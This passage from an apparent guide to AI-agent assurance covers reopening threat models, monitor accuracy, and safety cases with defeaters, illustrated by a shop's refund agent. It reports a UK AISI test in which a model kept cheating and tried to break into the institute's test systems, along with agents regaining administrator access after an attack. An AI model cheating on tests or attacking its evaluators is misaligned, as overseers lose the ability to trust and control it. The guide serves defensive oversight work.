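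A company should therefore keep measuring how accurate its monitors are. UK AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms when detecting cheating in tests, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some, the institute treats its counts as a minimum. The shop could test its monitor by adding 20 known false claims to a copy of each month's requests and counting how many raise an alert.

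### Events that should reopen the threat model

Monitoring covers only the signals that somebody chose. The shop should also go back to the whole assumption list after any of these events:

- A new model, tool, permission or shared service: The review comes before the change goes live. Permission to edit supplier records is what undid the payment agent's three layers, and whoever granted it probably saw it as routine.
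- A near miss: In one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert, and no damage followed. A team could have written the case off as a success for its alarms, but it is also evidence that an agent with an impossible task may attack the test itself.
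- An incident at the company: The review includes whatever the attacker may have left behind. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code from the earlier attack in the package service's storage, and used them to become administrators again.
- An incident elsewhere: Someone checks whether the company relies on the assumption that failed. Anthropic found its own three incidents because it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement.
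- A new attacker capability: A published test or a warning from a security agency may show that attackers can now do something the threat model rules out.
- A passed expiry date: The assumption counts as unsupported until its owner has reviewed it.

Most of these reviews can be short. The person making the change reads the assumption list, marks each one the change affects, and asks its owner whether the evidence still applies. If it doesn't, the shop repeats the relevant test before going ahead.

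No such list is complete. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on documenting safety arguments, points out that continuous checking systems need triggers specified in advance, so they can miss a change in the surroundings. For example, a popular video could teach people how to make false claims for broken goods without anything changing inside the shop. The shop should therefore also review the whole list every three months.

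### The assurance case and its defeaters

A review has to end in a decision about whether to keep running the agent. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision. It states a claim about the system, the argument for the claim, and the evidence supporting the argument. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

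A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate a claim. In an example from Gohar and colleagues, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater, written as an "unless" clause, is unexpected turbulence higher up. To write defeaters this way, a team has to look for what could make the claim wrong.

The shop's main claim might be that the support agent is safe enough to issue refunds automatically under a $3,000 daily cap. Three smaller claims support it:

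| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Defeater | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take more than $3,000 a day through the agent. | The payment software enforces the cap, and the agent can't change it. | An engineer with the agent's access tried to exceed the cap and failed. | Unless the payment company adds another way to pay refunds. | Closed; the payments engineer checks monthly. |
| Customers' orders stay private. | The database returns one customer's orders, and replies go only to the address on the order. | 400 attempts to expose another customer's order failed; nobody has tested the database permission directly. | Unless someone changes the address on the order. | Open, high severity |
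| Staff will notice a run of false claims within a week. | The daily total and missing parcels raise alerts. | None yet. | Unless a gang stays below both thresholds. | Open, moderate severity |

The shop can use the last defeater to estimate the losses its thresholds allow. A gang that made nine false $150 claims a week would never reach the threshold of 10 missing parcels, and could take $1,350 a week, or about $70,000 a year. The finance manager has to accept that loss, lower the threshold or require customers to return the goods.

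*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cautions that an open defeater is not evidence that the case will fail. One defeater in its table for an example case, that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, has high severity and no solution yet. The paper also notes that many of its defeaters would be fatal to an argument that the AI isn't capable of causing harm, but do less damage to a case that relies heavily on outside controls. METR's favorable view of Anthropic's July models rested mainly on their limited capability. The shop's argument about the daily cap should still hold for a more capable model, as long as that model can't change the cap.

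Assurance cases come from industries where products change slowly. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), they traditionally assume a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence and changes that people manage. All three assumptions are less reliable for AI agents, so the paper recommends tracking remaining unknowns, events that would invalidate the argument and changes in assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes linking safety claims to live measurements. At the shop, each defeater would refer to a signal in the monitoring table, so that an alert also shows which safety claim may no longer hold.

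Gohar and colleagues suggest recording each defeater on a card that lists the assumption behind it, who found it and how, how serious it is, what would reduce it, what to monitor, when to review it and what risk remains. They drew the contents from 46 papers and tried the cards on two systems, but there is no evidence yet that the cards prevent failures. They also warn that poor records let a company game an audit and project false confidence. The shop should ask someone who didn't write the case to look for defeaters, and it should keep a record of any it rejects and why.

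Suppose a fraudster phones the support desk, persuades an employee to change the email address on a customer's order, and then emails the agent for the delivery details. When the customer complains, the head of support learns that assumption 1 has failed. The privacy claim fails too, because the agent sends replies to whatever address is on the order. The claim about the $3,000 cap still holds, and any refund still goes to the original card, so the head of support can keep the agent running with less authority. It still reads emails and requests refunds, but an employee checks every reply before it goes out. Automatic replies resume once the support desk confirms every change of address with the customer at the old address and a tester has failed to get around the new procedure.

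If a refund reaches the wrong card, the cap still limits the loss, but the shop should stop automatic refunds until the payments engineer finds the cause. A refund missing from the agent's log, even one of $20, is a reason to stop the agent altogether, because the shop would no longer know what else the agent had left out, and any evidence from that log would be in doubt.
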